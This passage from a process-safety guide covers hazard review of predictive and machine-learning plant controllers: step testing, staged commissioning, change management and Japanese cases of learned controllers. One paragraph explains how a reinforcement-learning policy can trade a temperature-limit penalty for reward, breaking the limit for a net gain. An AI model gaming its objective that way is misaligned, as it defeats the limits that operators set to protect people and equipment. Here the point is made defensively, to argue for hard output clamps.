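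A second version of the controller optimises profit while keeping the process inside the safe region. The safety logic can also move this region, but the process is guaranteed to reach the new region only if the old one lies inside the area from which the new controller can recover. Otherwise the controller's calculation may have no solution, or the solution may never bring the process to the new region.

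The paper describes the design and refers to proofs of stability, but it has no test cases or results to show how many trips the method would prevent. The proofs assume that disturbances stay within a known bound, and the controller needs good measurements and a nonlinear model. Albalawi and colleagues warn that slow calculations on a large process could affect stability and safety, and they suggest splitting the work between two controllers, with the first calculating the moves that matter most for safety. As with the constraint that Marques and Alvarez took from a HAZOP, a review team should count the method as better control, not as a separate safeguard. The team should also add the safety logic unit to the control HAZOP, because a wrong $\rho_{sp}$ would put the safe region in the wrong place.

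*Model-Predictive Safety System for Predictive Detection of Operation Hazards*, by Soroush, Mohseni Ahooyi and colleagues, describes software that uses a process model only to warn people. The software checks whether any permitted control action could keep the process within its constraints for a set time ahead. It reports a definite hazard if no action could do so under normal assumptions, and a potential hazard if none could under the worst assumptions. The calculation is fairly quick because the software checks only the most aggressive permitted actions rather than searching for the best one.

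Their example is a simulated reactor that makes acrylic resin at 90 °C. With clean feed, no alarm sounded. In the hazardous case, the feed contained 0.5% of an inhibitor. The inhibitor slows the reaction at first, so unreacted monomer builds up and can later release its heat too quickly. A conventional temperature alarm can't detect the build-up itself, but the model-based system can because its constraints include the amount of unreacted monomer and the balance between the heat produced and the most heat the cooling jacket can remove.

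Soroush and colleagues assumed that the software could measure every variable and that the controller's model matched the reactor exactly, conditions much easier than those in a real plant. Still, a warning system with its own model would be a useful addition to a predictive controller, because a reversed gain in the controller would not affect the warning system. A drifting thermometer could still cause errors in both.

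### Whether operators can still run the unit by hand

All these fallback arrangements assume that an operator can take over. Lees, in *The Contribution of the Control System to Loss Prevention*, observed in the 1970s that automation was reducing operators' work to monitoring the process and handling faults, and that designers rarely analysed these tasks. Lees concluded that operators' emergency responses were reliable enough to be very useful but not to depend on for safety, which was why plants were adopting trips. Consistent with this, HSE assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action once in ten demands, or once in 100 with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

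Predictive control probably makes it harder for operators to take over because it leaves them little time to practice. A controller that runs 98% of the time is off for about 175 hours a year, or 35 hours for each of five shift crews, and some of those hours will be during shutdowns. Hydrocarbon Processing quotes a refinery manager in West Virginia who reported close to 100% uptime, which would leave almost no time for practice. According to the same article, a significant proportion of older controllers were off within a few years of commissioning, so crews on those units would have had plenty of practice running without them.

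Plants also lose knowledge when experienced staff leave. Rockwell Automation's *How to evaluate and mitigate process control safety risks* describes how each shift has a little less knowledge and experience as key staff retire or find better jobs. Rezabek writes in *Control* that the engineers who chose a loop's settings have often retired, and that network specialists now look after many control systems and may not know that a setting exists. Both articles give the opinions of experienced people, and neither measures how well operators control a unit by hand.

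A company can use a simulator to test how well its crews take over when the controller fails. Each crew could start with the hydrotreater 2 °C below its bed limit and the controller in the middle of a move, then lose the server without warning. The crew passes if it notices the alarm, keeps every bed below 383 °C for the next hour and can explain which setpoints it changed first. If most crews fail, the company can schedule regular hours of manual running, give the unit more margin or have the automatic fallback handle more of the response. It should also stop assuming in its LOPA that the operator succeeds nine times out of ten.

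## Commissioning the controller and reviewing later changes

Most predictive controllers get their model from a step test like the 26-day one at Izmit, in which engineers change setpoints on the running unit and record how the controlled variables (CVs) respond. Step testing and model fitting often take more than half of a project's time, according to Darby and colleagues.

### Disturbing the plant on purpose

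*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Distillation Model-Predictive Control Projects* warns that a step test can push a unit past its process, equipment, safety or environmental limits. The predictive controller is not yet running to correct a bad move, and engineers sometimes disable other controls. If they switch off a level controller to get cleaner data, for example, a vessel may overfill or run dry. The management of change (MOC) for the test should list every loop engineers disable and name the person who will restore it.

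Engineers and operators usually agree on the size of each move at the operator's console. White's *A world without step testing* describes a typical exchange about a fractionator, a column that separates oil into products. The engineer asks to raise the top temperature by 5 degrees. The operator objects that this could put products off specification, dry out a tray and burn out the pump that draws from it. The engineer offers 3 degrees, the shift supervisor says there is no time, and they settle for 2. White works for Imubit, which sells a controller that needs no step test, so the account may emphasize the friction. Even so, the operator identified a real hazard, and the group then chose the size of the move by bargaining.

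A short calculation would be a better basis for choosing the step size. McMillan and Weiner's *Model Predictive Control* gives a rule of thumb that the smallest useful step is more than five times the valve's dead band (the change in signal that the valve ignores) and produces a response five times the measurement noise. The unit's limits determine the largest safe step.

Suppose a hydrotreater bed is at 374 °C with a limit of 380 °C, and the team keeps 2 °C in reserve for disturbances. The test step may then heat the bed by up to 4 °C. If the noise is 0.5 °C, the response has to be at least 2.5 °C, which takes a step of 1.7 °C at the expected gain of 1.5. But the test is meant to measure the gain, which could be as high as 2.5. At that gain, the largest safe step is 4/2.5 = 1.6 °C, slightly less than the 1.7 °C needed at the expected gain. The team could begin with 1.6 °C anyway. If the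 bed rises by about 2.4 °C, the gain is close to 1.5 and the next step can be as large as 2.7 °C. Starting with a downward step would be safer, though some diesel might contain too much sulphur.

In White's account the operators make the moves at the engineer's request, so they can refuse one. They should also be able to stop the test at any time without giving a reason, because an operator who has to argue for stopping while a bed is heating up will probably stop too late. It helps to write down beforehand the setpoints to return to and the conditions for stopping, such as a bed above 379 °C or a quench valve more than 80% open.

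### Automated step tests

Manual step tests often need engineers on site around the clock. *Automated closed loop step testing of process units* (Harmse, 2004), a patent for the software company AspenTech, describes a method that needs much less supervision. A preliminary predictive controller runs during the test, and the software makes a step only while all the controlled variables are within safe limits.

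*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) describes an automated test at a Saudi Aramco refinery. Software moved seven inputs at once on a catalytic reformer, a unit that raises the octane of gasoline. The test took about four days, much less than the original manual test. Such software is designed to keep every variable within its limits.

The protection depends on the preliminary model. Harmse accepts a rough model but says that the signs of its responses must be correct, and that a gain that is too high is safer than one that is too low. This is because a high gain makes the corrections too small, whereas a low one makes the controller overcorrect, as in the control HAZOP example. If the model gain is a third of the true one, the swings grow, so a bed that starts 3 °C too hot becomes 6 °C too cold and then 12 °C too hot.

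Harmse checks the preliminary model by making large changes to targets or limits on the live unit. If the response is unstable, the engineer raises the suspect model gain, for instance by doubling it, and tries again. This may be acceptable on a distillation column that tolerates upsets, but on a catalyst bed the engineers should look for instability in a simulation first.

A test that moves several inputs at once can also put them all in their hotter positions together. Suppose seven inputs switch at random between a high and a low value every half hour. All seven will be in their hotter positions for 1/128 of the time, or about 1.5 of the 192 half-hours in a four-day test. If each adds 1.5 °C to the same bed, the total is 10.5 °C. The software should predict this rise and cancel a step, but only if its model is right. The team should therefore apply the sum it used to check combinations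 of clamps to the test as well.

The test software at Saudi Aramco ran on its own server, which exchanged data with the controller. The fallback tests should therefore include loss of this connection, because a failure halfway through a step could leave a setpoint at its test value. Yokogawa's *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry* describes triggering an automatic step test whenever the model no longer matches the plant. On a hazardous reactor, a person should decide when such a test begins, since the software may have no data showing that maintenance staff are working on the spare quench valve.

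Some projects avoid the step test. *Step-Test Free Apc Implementation Using Dynamic Simulation* describes a project at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden, where a step test was not feasible on a column that separates propylene from propane, so engineers designed the controller with a dynamic simulation. This avoids the disturbance a test would cause, but nobody has measured the gains on the plant before the controller starts, so the first limits should be narrower.

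### What to finish before switching on

Some HAZOP actions need the controller to be running, so the team can't close them all before start-up and needs to set a stage by which each must be closed. In the illustrative worksheet, for instance, the process engineer signs for the direction of each reactor gain before the controller sends anything, and the control engineer then confirms it with a small test move, which is the first thing the controller sends.

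It is easy to leave operator training too late. Darby and colleagues describe training on the live controller as beginning during commissioning, but management of change (MOC) procedures normally require operators to be trained before start-up. Crews could learn the basics on a simulator and then practise on the unit. The controller should be off during a crew's shifts until that crew has had the simulator training.

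Operator training has to cover correct controller behaviour that looks wrong. In an example from Forbes and colleagues, a controller adjusts two steam pressures to control the moisture of paper at two points in a machine. When one pressure reaches its limit, the controller lets the first moisture fall below target to bring the second closer to its target. An operator used to single loops may think the controller has overreacted and switch it off. Other operators leave everything to the controller, which seems more dangerous because a HAZOP often relies on someone watching.

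Fallback tests should also come before the first start, even when the controller has performed well in a simulator. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, reported satisfactory simulator tests of a predictive controller for steam temperature when nobody had yet verified that it could take over from another controller.

### Starting in stages

The following order is a reasoned suggestion for a hydrotreater, and companies will vary it.

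| Stage | What the controller may move | What the team needs to see before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Nothing on the plant | Every MV settles in the expected direction, and conflicts between limits end as the review intended |
| Prediction only | Nothing; the outputs are disconnected | Predictions follow the readings after operators move each MV |
| One MV | Inlet temperature, within 1 °C of its present value | The bed moves the right way by about the right amount, and fallback works |
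| A few MVs | Inlet and quench, within narrow limits | The MVs do not push against each other |
| All MVs | Everything, with limits widened in steps | Each crew has run the controller and switched it off |

Simulation can reveal some errors in the gains. McMillan and Weiner, for example, mention an MV that moves in the wrong direction as the simulated unit settles. But a simulator that uses the controller's own model will miss some errors, because the simulated plant has the same ones.

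Running the controller without sending its outputs to the unit tests the model at little risk, but only for the manipulated variables (MVs) that the operators move. If they leave the inlet temperature alone for a week, a model gain with the wrong sign for that temperature causes no prediction error, and the team may conclude that the model is excellent. The engineer should ask the operators to make a small move in each MV during this stage.

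When only one MV is connected, the controller will use it to correct every CV that is switched on. If that MV is the inlet temperature and the diesel has too much sulphur, the controller will raise the temperature, even though with all its MVs connected it might have changed something else too. The team therefore has to choose the CVs for each stage as well as the MVs. Limits that protect equipment should stay on throughout, but quality targets can be switched on later.

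Narrow limits reduce the harm a bad model can do, but they also hide some faults. *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006) explains that an MV at its limit drops out of the calculation, which changes how the controller uses the others. A controller that behaves well with eight of its ten MVs at their limits may behave differently once those eight are free to move. The commissioning team should therefore widen the limits gradually, allowing time at each setting for the unit to settle and go through a few ordinary disturbances.

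The model may also change during these weeks. Darby and colleagues estimate that 50 to 70% of the commissioning effort concerns models, and say that engineers typically replace some models or adjust gains until control is acceptable. The controller that enters service may therefore differ from the one the HAZOP team reviewed. Before handover, the control engineer should compare the final gains, limits and weights with the reviewed versions, and the process engineer should sign for each difference that affects the reactor.

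### Which later changes reopen the review

A company has a legal duty to review changes to a hazardous process, but the team need only revisit the parts of the control HAZOP that a change affects. The entries below are inferences from how the controller works.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted model or edited gain | A response has the wrong sign or size | The changed gains, and any clamps based on them |
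| New CV | It uses an MV that was holding another CV at its limit | Priorities, conflicts and the rule for bad readings |
| Wider engineer limit | The controller can heat a bed further | Combined clamps and the operator's time to respond |
| New prices or priorities | The unit settles against different limits | Economic targets and the margins at the new point |
| Software upgrade | Defaults, timers or failure behaviour change | Bad-input and fallback tests |
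| Retuned DCS loop | The unit responds faster or slower than the model predicts | The affected predictions, then a staged restart |
| Process modification | The model describes the old unit | The model and the staged start |

Retuning a DCS loop is easy to overlook because nobody changes the predictive controller itself. The controller's model includes the response of the DCS loops beneath it, so a large change in a loop's tuning makes the model wrong, as Mark Darby explains in a later part of McMillan and Weiner's *Model Predictive Control*. The instrument engineer who retunes the loop may not know that the controller depends on it.

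Process modifications can quickly end a controller's useful life. Tesoro's Mandan refinery in North Dakota commissioned a predictive controller on its crude unit in 2001. It ran for only about a year, until process changes in the distillation section, according to Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007). Major shutdowns can have a similar effect. White says that companies should ideally rebuild the controller after each one but rarely do, because the expected return is low.

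Prices need a more flexible rule, since planners may change them every week. The company could approve a range of prices instead of each change. Suppose each extra degree at the hydrotreater's inlet costs $200 a day in fuel and catalyst life, and earns $150 a day because cleaner diesel can be blended with more high-sulphur stock. The controller then chooses the lowest temperature that meets the sulphur limit, 344 °C in the earlier example. If the earnings rise to $250, the controller raises the temperature to the upper limit of 350 °C and the bed settles 9 °C hotter. The temperature target jumps when the earnings pass $200, so planners could change prices freely as long as the earnings stay within perhaps $190. Anything higher would need a review of the hotter operating point.

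An engineer should sign off on refitted models even when software does the fitting. Forbes and colleagues say that most packages can automatically download a new model into a running controller, but that engineers still have to scrutinise influential models and understand why the process has changed. A lower gain from inlet temperature to bed temperature might mean that the catalyst has aged or that a thermometer is failing. If the thermometer is failing, the new model would make the controller heat the bed more strongly because of a bad reading.

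### Small edits that add up

Many edits to the controller take a few seconds and don't change any drawing. Engineers can adjust prices, move penalties and gain multipliers while the controller is running, and according to Forbes and colleagues they typically do so as the need arises. Nobody raises a work order or buys a part, the usual prompts for an MOC. David Shook of the software company Matrikon wrote in Oil & Gas Journal that most of the companies he had encountered lacked rigorous procedures for maintaining these controllers.

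Engineers may review each edit and still miss the combined effect. The bed in the earlier example starts 10 °C below its alarm and can heat by 0.5 °C a minute, so it could reach the alarm in 20 minutes. It may run on a predicted temperature for 10 of those minutes, which leaves the operator 10 minutes for a response that takes five.

| Edit | Time to reach the alarm | Time on prediction | Time left for the operator |
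|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Bed limit raised by 2 °C | 16 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Prediction allowed for 4 minutes longer | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Both | 16 minutes | 14 minutes | 2 minutes |

The two edits together leave the operator too little time, even though each would pass a review on its own. Different engineers might request them a year apart.

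Delta HAZOP, the periodic review of gradual changes, can find such combinations. IChemE Safety Centre's *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024) replaces guide words with evidence of what has changed since the last study. The team looks at process trends, near misses, temporary changes that have stayed open, and changes that bypassed MOC, and compares the plant's behaviour with earlier assumptions. If a safety device operates once a month and the HAZOP team assumed once a year at most, something has changed even if no document records it.

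The guide's checklist covers changes to controls and interlocks. Its items include checking whether new displays make it harder for operators to find the information they need in an upset, and looking for manual overrides. For a predictive controller, the most useful preparation would be to compare the current configuration file with the one saved at commissioning. The team could then review every changed gain, limit, weight, timer and critical mark in one sitting. Trish Kerin, director of the IChemE Safety Centre, says in Operations Engineer's *What's up with HAZOPs?* that the method looks more broadly than a standard HAZOP at how each section interacts with the rest. This suits a controller that links several sections.

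Delta HAZOP can be used only if the unit already has a good HAZOP from its operating life that reflects the current plant, and has had no significant incident or near miss since. If the only HAZOP predates the controller, there is no baseline for the controller's hazards, and a control HAZOP should come first. The guide warns that the method may be unsuitable if the plant's drawings do not show all the changes, because this may mean that MOC has been failing. Delta HAZOP can therefore catch a few edits that MOC missed, but a plant with many such edits probably needs a full new study.

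### Controllers that spend much of their time off

Figures from the early 2000s suggest that many controllers lost value soon after commissioning. According to Oil & Gas Journal, applications commonly delivered only half of their original value within three years. The journal also cites a survey, reported by Shell, in which advanced control ran 86% of the time on average (51 days off per year), and a study of ethylene plants that found 77% (84 days off per year).

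According to Shook's article, a quarter of controllers fail within months, another 40% fail within about three years, 25% continue with reduced benefits, and 10% improve. The article gives no source for these percentages, and Matrikon sold the kind of monitoring software that the successful 10% are said to use. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the uptime averages, because average uptime could not exceed 35% if 65% of controllers had failed and stayed off. Either the surveys left out abandoned controllers, or "fail" includes controllers that were still running but providing little benefit.

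There is little newer evidence. Around 2013, Darby told McMillan and Weiner that many predictive controllers ran more than 90% of the time, but this was an informal estimate, not an average. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 33% of Japanese users called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem. PTQ's *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025) still describes advanced control as often underused or turned off when it drifts, but gives no figures. The problem evidently persists, but these sources do not show whether it has become less common.

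Low uptime affects the hazard review as well as profit. If the HAZOP lists the controller as a safeguard against another fault, that safeguard is missing whenever the controller is off. At 77% uptime, the controller is off 23% of the time, so it can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1/0.23, or about 4.3. The real factor is probably lower, because operators tend to switch the controller off when the unit is already running abnormally.

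The operating point can be a more immediate problem. In the earlier example, the controller held a bed at 378 °C with swings of 2 °C, while manual control allowed swings of 6 °C around 374 °C. If operators switch the controller off without changing the setpoints, the bed temperature swings by 6 °C around 378 °C and reaches 384 °C, above the alarm at 383 °C. The operating instructions should include cooling the bed by about 4 °C whenever the controller will be off for more than a short time.

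Long stops also leave crews out of practice with the controller, and the plant keeps changing while nobody checks the model, so restarting after six months can be much like a first start. A sensible rule would be to return the controller to the prediction-only stage after any long stop or major shutdown, then reconnect the MVs a few at a time.

Raising uptime would not by itself restore the review's assumptions. *Making APC Work*, in The Chemical Engineer, notes that managers often use uptime to judge an application's health. But a controller can be on all year while operators have narrowed its limits so far that it can hardly move. A record of why each stop happened and which MVs were free to move is more useful. If operators switched the controller off ten times in a month because it kept cutting the quench, the reviewers need to see that record before anyone sets an uptime target.

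## Machine-learning controllers in operating plants

A few plants now use machine learning to build a part of the controller that engineers would otherwise derive from a step test. Three Japanese cases are publicly described in useful detail: a distillation column at a synthetic rubber company's plant and two units at an oil refinery. All three units separate mixtures, so none has a catalyst bed where the reaction can run away, which is what makes a hydrotreater dangerous.

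### Three designs

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between learning a model of the plant and learning the controller itself. Yokogawa (2022), comparing AI uses in plants, describes a third design, in which software enters target values for existing controllers, a job operators otherwise do. Where a company can enforce limits depends on which design it chooses.

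| Design | What the software learns | What it sends | Where limits apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model in a predictive controller | How the plant responds to each move | Setpoints or valve positions that a search has chosen | In the search, then at the clamps |
| Learned policy | Which move to make for each set of readings | Setpoints or valve positions, directly | As penalties during training, then at the clamps |
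| Learned optimiser | Which targets give the best results | Targets for existing controllers | In the existing controllers, then at their clamps |

The earlier hydrotreater bed, at 370 °C with a limit of 380 °C, shows the difference. Suppose a learned model puts the gain at 0.5 instead of the true 1.5. The search will accept a 20 °C rise at the inlet because the model predicts a bed temperature of exactly 380 °C. The clamp still limits the inlet rise to 6 °C, which heats the bed by 9 °C, to 379 °C.

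A policy turns the current readings directly into moves, and need not forecast the bed temperature for comparison with a limit. Engineers often produce a policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries moves on a simulator, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts the policy to raise its total score. They can include a limit in the reward as a penalty, but gains elsewhere in the score can outweigh it. For example, if the software gains one point for each minute of low steam use and loses ten for each minute above a temperature limit, a policy that breaks the limit for one minute to gain 15 minutes of low steam use comes out five points ahead. A limit in the reward is therefore soft, and engineers have to enforce a hard limit separately, on the policy's output.

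The third design preserves the most existing protection. If a learned optimiser sets a bed temperature target of 390 °C, a predictive controller with its own limit of 380 °C should not follow the target past that limit. This works only if the optimiser does not have permission to change the limit.

Mitsui Chemicals has worked on a system close to the third design, except that it does not send targets by itself. According to METI's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第 4 回）議事録* (2023), the minutes of a meeting between Japan's industry ministry and plant operators, the software uses reinforcement learning on a simulator to find good operating conditions and shows them to the operator, who decides whether to follow them. On a real plant that the company uses for training, this guidance cut the time needed to change load by about 40% compared with operators' usual practice. Mitsui was then adapting the system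 for a production plant and aimed to finish by March 2024.

### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented learned policy controls a column in Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Waste heat and steam supply the column's energy, and weather changes disturb both the liquid level and the product quality.

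Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level and use as much waste heat as possible. JSR had tried ordinary loops and APC on the column, but neither could handle the disturbances and variations in the heat source. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company deliberately chose a job that conventional control had not solved and did not want to replace loops that worked well. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, though the account of the project is Sakura's.

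Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning method, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. They tested it on a training rig with three water tanks in 2019 and on a simulated chemical plant in 2020. At Yokkaichi, the policy sets the two valves directly instead of sending setpoints to control loops.

JSR described the trial to METI soon after it ended, and the ministry's *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022) records the stages. The team built a simulator from design data and checked it against past operation. The software then trained on the simulator, where a month of plant time took a day, rather than by trial and error on the real column. Next, the team installed the system on site and checked its behaviour with live readings and two years of past data.

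For the following three months, operators entered the policy's valve settings by hand. Product quality varied and the level at the bottom of the column swung too much, which showed that the earlier stages had not removed every fault. The team analysed the policy's behaviour, improved the policy and continued with the steadiest version.

Having operators enter the settings by hand also replaced the prediction-only stage, which does not work for a policy that makes no forecasts. Engineers can judge only the moves such a policy proposes, and the surest way to learn what a move does is to make it. In 2026, Sakura said this stage had lasted six months. JSR's figure of three months, reported in March 2022, seems more reliable because the trial had just ended, but Sakura may have counted some of the earlier checks.

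The policy then controlled the two valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Nobody adjusted either valve by hand, and all the product met its specification. JSR acknowledged that the results tended to be high, though not by enough to affect quality.

### What four years of running can show

ENEOS Materials kept the controller. In March 2023, the company told METI that the controller had run more than 95% of the time over a year that included a pause to replace the policy with a new version. The controller could therefore have been off for up to about 18 days that year. According to Sakura, by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

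The main published benefit is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, reported in a joint release by ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa (2023). According to a footnote, the figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the column's total steam use may not have fallen by 40%. The result also does not show that a learned policy outperforms a good predictive controller, because the column had no predictive controller in service.

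Four quiet years are also weaker evidence about rare failures than they sound. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is

$$P(0)=e^{-4\lambda}$$

If the controller failed 0.75 times a year on average, the chance of four years without a failure would be about 5%, so the record rules out a rate much higher than that with 95% confidence. Supporting the usual LOPA figure of 0.1 failures a year would take about 30 years without a failure. The record does show that the column can run under machine-learning control through several winters, summers and maintenance shutdowns, which no simulator could have established.

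The accounts differ on what happened to the policy at the first of those shutdowns. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials listed as a benefit that the same policy could stay in use after modifications to the plant. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with interviews at the plant, reports that a new and more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. The old version may have worked well, and the team may have wanted a better one. The replacement matters more to a hazard review than the reason for it, because retraining can change the policy's response to every combination of readings at once, whereas an engineer who edits one gain knows which response has changed.

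### Safeguards and fallback at Yokkaichi

Sakura gives the clearest account of the safeguards. Rule-based limits constrain the policy, the DCS alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop the policy and return to conventional operation. Sakura's principle was that the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". In 2022, Yokogawa and JSR also reported that they had planned how staff would respond if the AI system malfunctioned. These accounts do not give the values of the limits or the position each valve takes when the policy stops.

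The fallback is weaker than on a unit with good DCS loops because nothing had controlled these two valves automatically before. When the policy stops, an operator has to resume the old manual routine. The 15-minute interval suggests that the column can usually tolerate fixed valves for about that long, but perhaps not in a sudden rainstorm. At 95% uptime, each of five crews would get at most about 88 hours of manual practice a year.

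Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could always stop the AI. Yet one of them recalled several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they might stop it. The AI was moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of. They were able to stop it but evidently did not feel free to do so. The delay of a phone call probably matters little on a distillation column, but it could use up most of the four minutes that the catalyst bed had before reaching its limit.

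The staff came to trust the policy, which keeps the level within 5% of its target, and now regard its unexpected moves as a source of new know-how. Sakura described sending the policy back for more training whenever its behaviour was hard to explain, but some such behaviour evidently remained. The staff may be right that they can learn from it, but an operator who has learned to accept strange moves from a good policy may also accept them when the cause is a drifting level sensor.

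### Two units at the Kawasaki refinery

The refiner ENEOS, part of the same group as ENEOS Materials, has used a different design at its Kawasaki refinery, essentially a predictive controller with a learned model inside it. It developed the software with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. ENEOS told METI in 2022 that the learned model predicts how the plant's readings will develop. The software then searches for the best moves that keep those readings within their upper and lower limits, sends the result to the control system, and repeats the prediction every few minutes.

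ENEOS trained the model on past plant data, a large quantity of simulator data and some of its operators' know-how. The mixture makes sense because, as Himmel and colleagues point out, historical data may not represent a plant after modifications or years of wear. Operators also keep a plant away from dangerous conditions, so its records contain few examples of them. A simulator can supply such examples, but they are only as accurate as its equations.

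The first unit extracts butadiene. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) announced a trial that ran for two consecutive days. ENEOS told the ministry that nobody moved a valve and no alarm sounded during the trial. Continuous operation began in January 2023. According to ENEOS (2023), the system uses 363 sensors for prediction, monitors 13 key factors such as temperature, pressure and product condition, and adjusts nine valves.

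In 2022, ENEOS had described the same unit as having about 12 manipulated and 25 controlled variables. The later figures may cover only the most important variables, or the design may have changed between the trial and regular use. A review team would need to know which, because if the controller still adjusts about 12 valves, a HAZOP of nine would miss some of them.

The second unit is an atmospheric distillation unit, which performs the first separation of crude oil in a refinery. ENEOS (2024) reports continuous operation since January 2024, with 930 sensors to monitor, 24 key factors and 13 valves. The hardest part is switching from one crude oil to another, which disturbs the whole column. In March 2023 the company told METI that it had nearly achieved stable operation under steady conditions and would attempt crude switches from April. Continuous operation began about nine months after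 the planned start of those attempts.

ENEOS claims that AI operation is more economical and efficient than manual operation on the first unit, and more stable and efficient on the second. Its announcements don't give percentages, uptime or the number of times operators took over, so these results are harder to assess than those from Yokkaichi. ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular AI operation.

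If each of the 930 sensor readings went bad briefly once every 200 days, the rate in the earlier illustration, the controller would receive four or five bad readings a day. It could not stop for each one, so it would have to tolerate or replace them. ENEOS's announcements do not describe how the controller handles bad readings.

ENEOS planned to extend the system to a fluidised catalytic cracker and a catalytic reformer. Both contain reactors, where a wrong move can have faster and more serious consequences. In 2022 the company hoped to have the system on several of Kawasaki's main units by about 2024. It told METI in both 2022 and 2023 that development was very difficult and expensive.

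### The reviews before start-up

Japan has official guidance on assessing this kind of software. It responds to doubts among plant owners, one of whom said in interviews that the company would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI until somebody could assess its reliability. The second edition, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), sets out three steps:

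1. The company states what the whole system must achieve in use.
2. It turns this into requirements for the machine-learning component, with one of four levels for avoiding risk and one of three for performance.
3. Those levels determine how strict the company must be about training data, testing and later maintenance.

The guidance covers only the machine-learning component, not hardware failures, other software, operators' procedures or cyber security. It states that companies must still carry out an MOC when the component changes a facility or procedure. A company that followed all of the guidance would still not have reviewed the hazards of the whole controller. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarified how the assessment relates to conventional methods such as HAZOP.

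The butadiene unit at Kawasaki has the fullest public record of a review. ENEOS told METI that the unit already had a HAZOP, an MOC and interlocks, but that reliability was hard to judge because no earlier plant had run under AI control. The company therefore also worked through the ministries' guidance. The minutes do not make clear whether the HAZOP and the MOC covered the learned controller or only the unit before the controller was added.

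ENEOS's assessment found two gaps. The system was meant for steady operation, so the company needed to state that start-up and shutdown were outside its scope. The system's predictions were also less accurate where training data were scarce, so it needed a warning for those conditions. ENEOS was still developing that warning in March 2022, and did not say in its later announcements whether the warning was ready when continuous operation began in January 2023.

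The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) requires the ENEOS system to report "this is an unknown field" when the plant leaves the trained range. This warning does the same job as the range check on an inferential's inputs. The requirement focuses on the more dangerous mistake, treating an unfamiliar condition as familiar. The summary also requires the software's outputs to stay within a range that is safe for the equipment.

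*On Best Practice of Quality Management for ML-Based Systems* (Maruyama, 2024) probably describes the same system. Maruyama, who has a post at Preferred Networks, calls it System C and does not name the plant, so the match with ENEOS is an inference. The developers combined a HAZOP with the ministries' guidance. An existing rule-based system filters out unwanted outputs and keeps each valve opening within a range based on the HAZOP.

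This is good evidence that a hazard review supplied limits for a learned controller. Maruyama's further claim, that the guardrail removes the hazards that come from the machine-learning component, seems too strong. Like ordinary clamps, separate ranges for nine valves still allow all $2^9=512$ combinations of minimum and maximum settings, and they limit the resulting temperatures and levels only indirectly.

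The published assessment for the Yokkaichi column, summarized by the ministries in March 2021, covers an earlier arrangement in which an operator could accept or reject the reference system's suggestions. Ten months later, the policy was controlling the valves directly. Under the guidance, the required level of risk avoidance depends partly on whether a person can prevent harm, so removing the operator from each decision could call for a stricter assessment.

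According to Yokogawa's release on the 35-day trial, JSR was responsible for evaluating safety and choosing the safety systems for introducing AI control in a real plant. JSR says that safety was its first priority and that plant staff took part in the checks. The operating company therefore reviewed the controller's safety, but neither account mentions a HAZOP or any other method, or lists the hazards considered. Two of those involved, Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masataka Masutani of JSR, had served on the committee that wrote the ministries' guidance. They must have known the method well, but neither account identifies a reviewer from outside the two companies.

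ENEOS's announcement about the crude unit does not mention safeguards or a hazard review, but this is not evidence that the company skipped the review. The ministries' guidance calls for a separate assessment of each installation, so the assessment of the butadiene unit would not have been enough for the crude unit.

Future cases may be even less publicly documented. In 2023 METI was preparing a scheme under which companies with strong safety management could record minor equipment changes themselves instead of reporting them to the authorities afterwards. The higher of its two grades would also require a company to adopt technology that improves decision-making. If a learned controller counts as a minor change, the scheme could encourage a company to install one and let it keep the evidence of the review in its own files.

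## Which review steps carry over to machine-learning controllers

A review team can check clamps, fallback and trips in much the usual way for any learned controller, because they restrict what reaches the plant whatever software calculated the setpoint. Inspecting the controller's model is harder, because the established method relies on a model small enough for people to read. The review therefore depends on whether the software learned a process model inside a predictive controller, a policy that turns readings directly into moves, or the targets that an optimiser sends to existing controllers.

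### Deciding whether to hold a review

All three designs need an MOC for the same reasons that a plant's first predictive controller does. A short study is easiest to justify for a learned optimiser that sends its targets to a predictive controller the company has already reviewed, because that controller's limits still apply. It is hardest to justify when a policy moves valves that only operators moved before.

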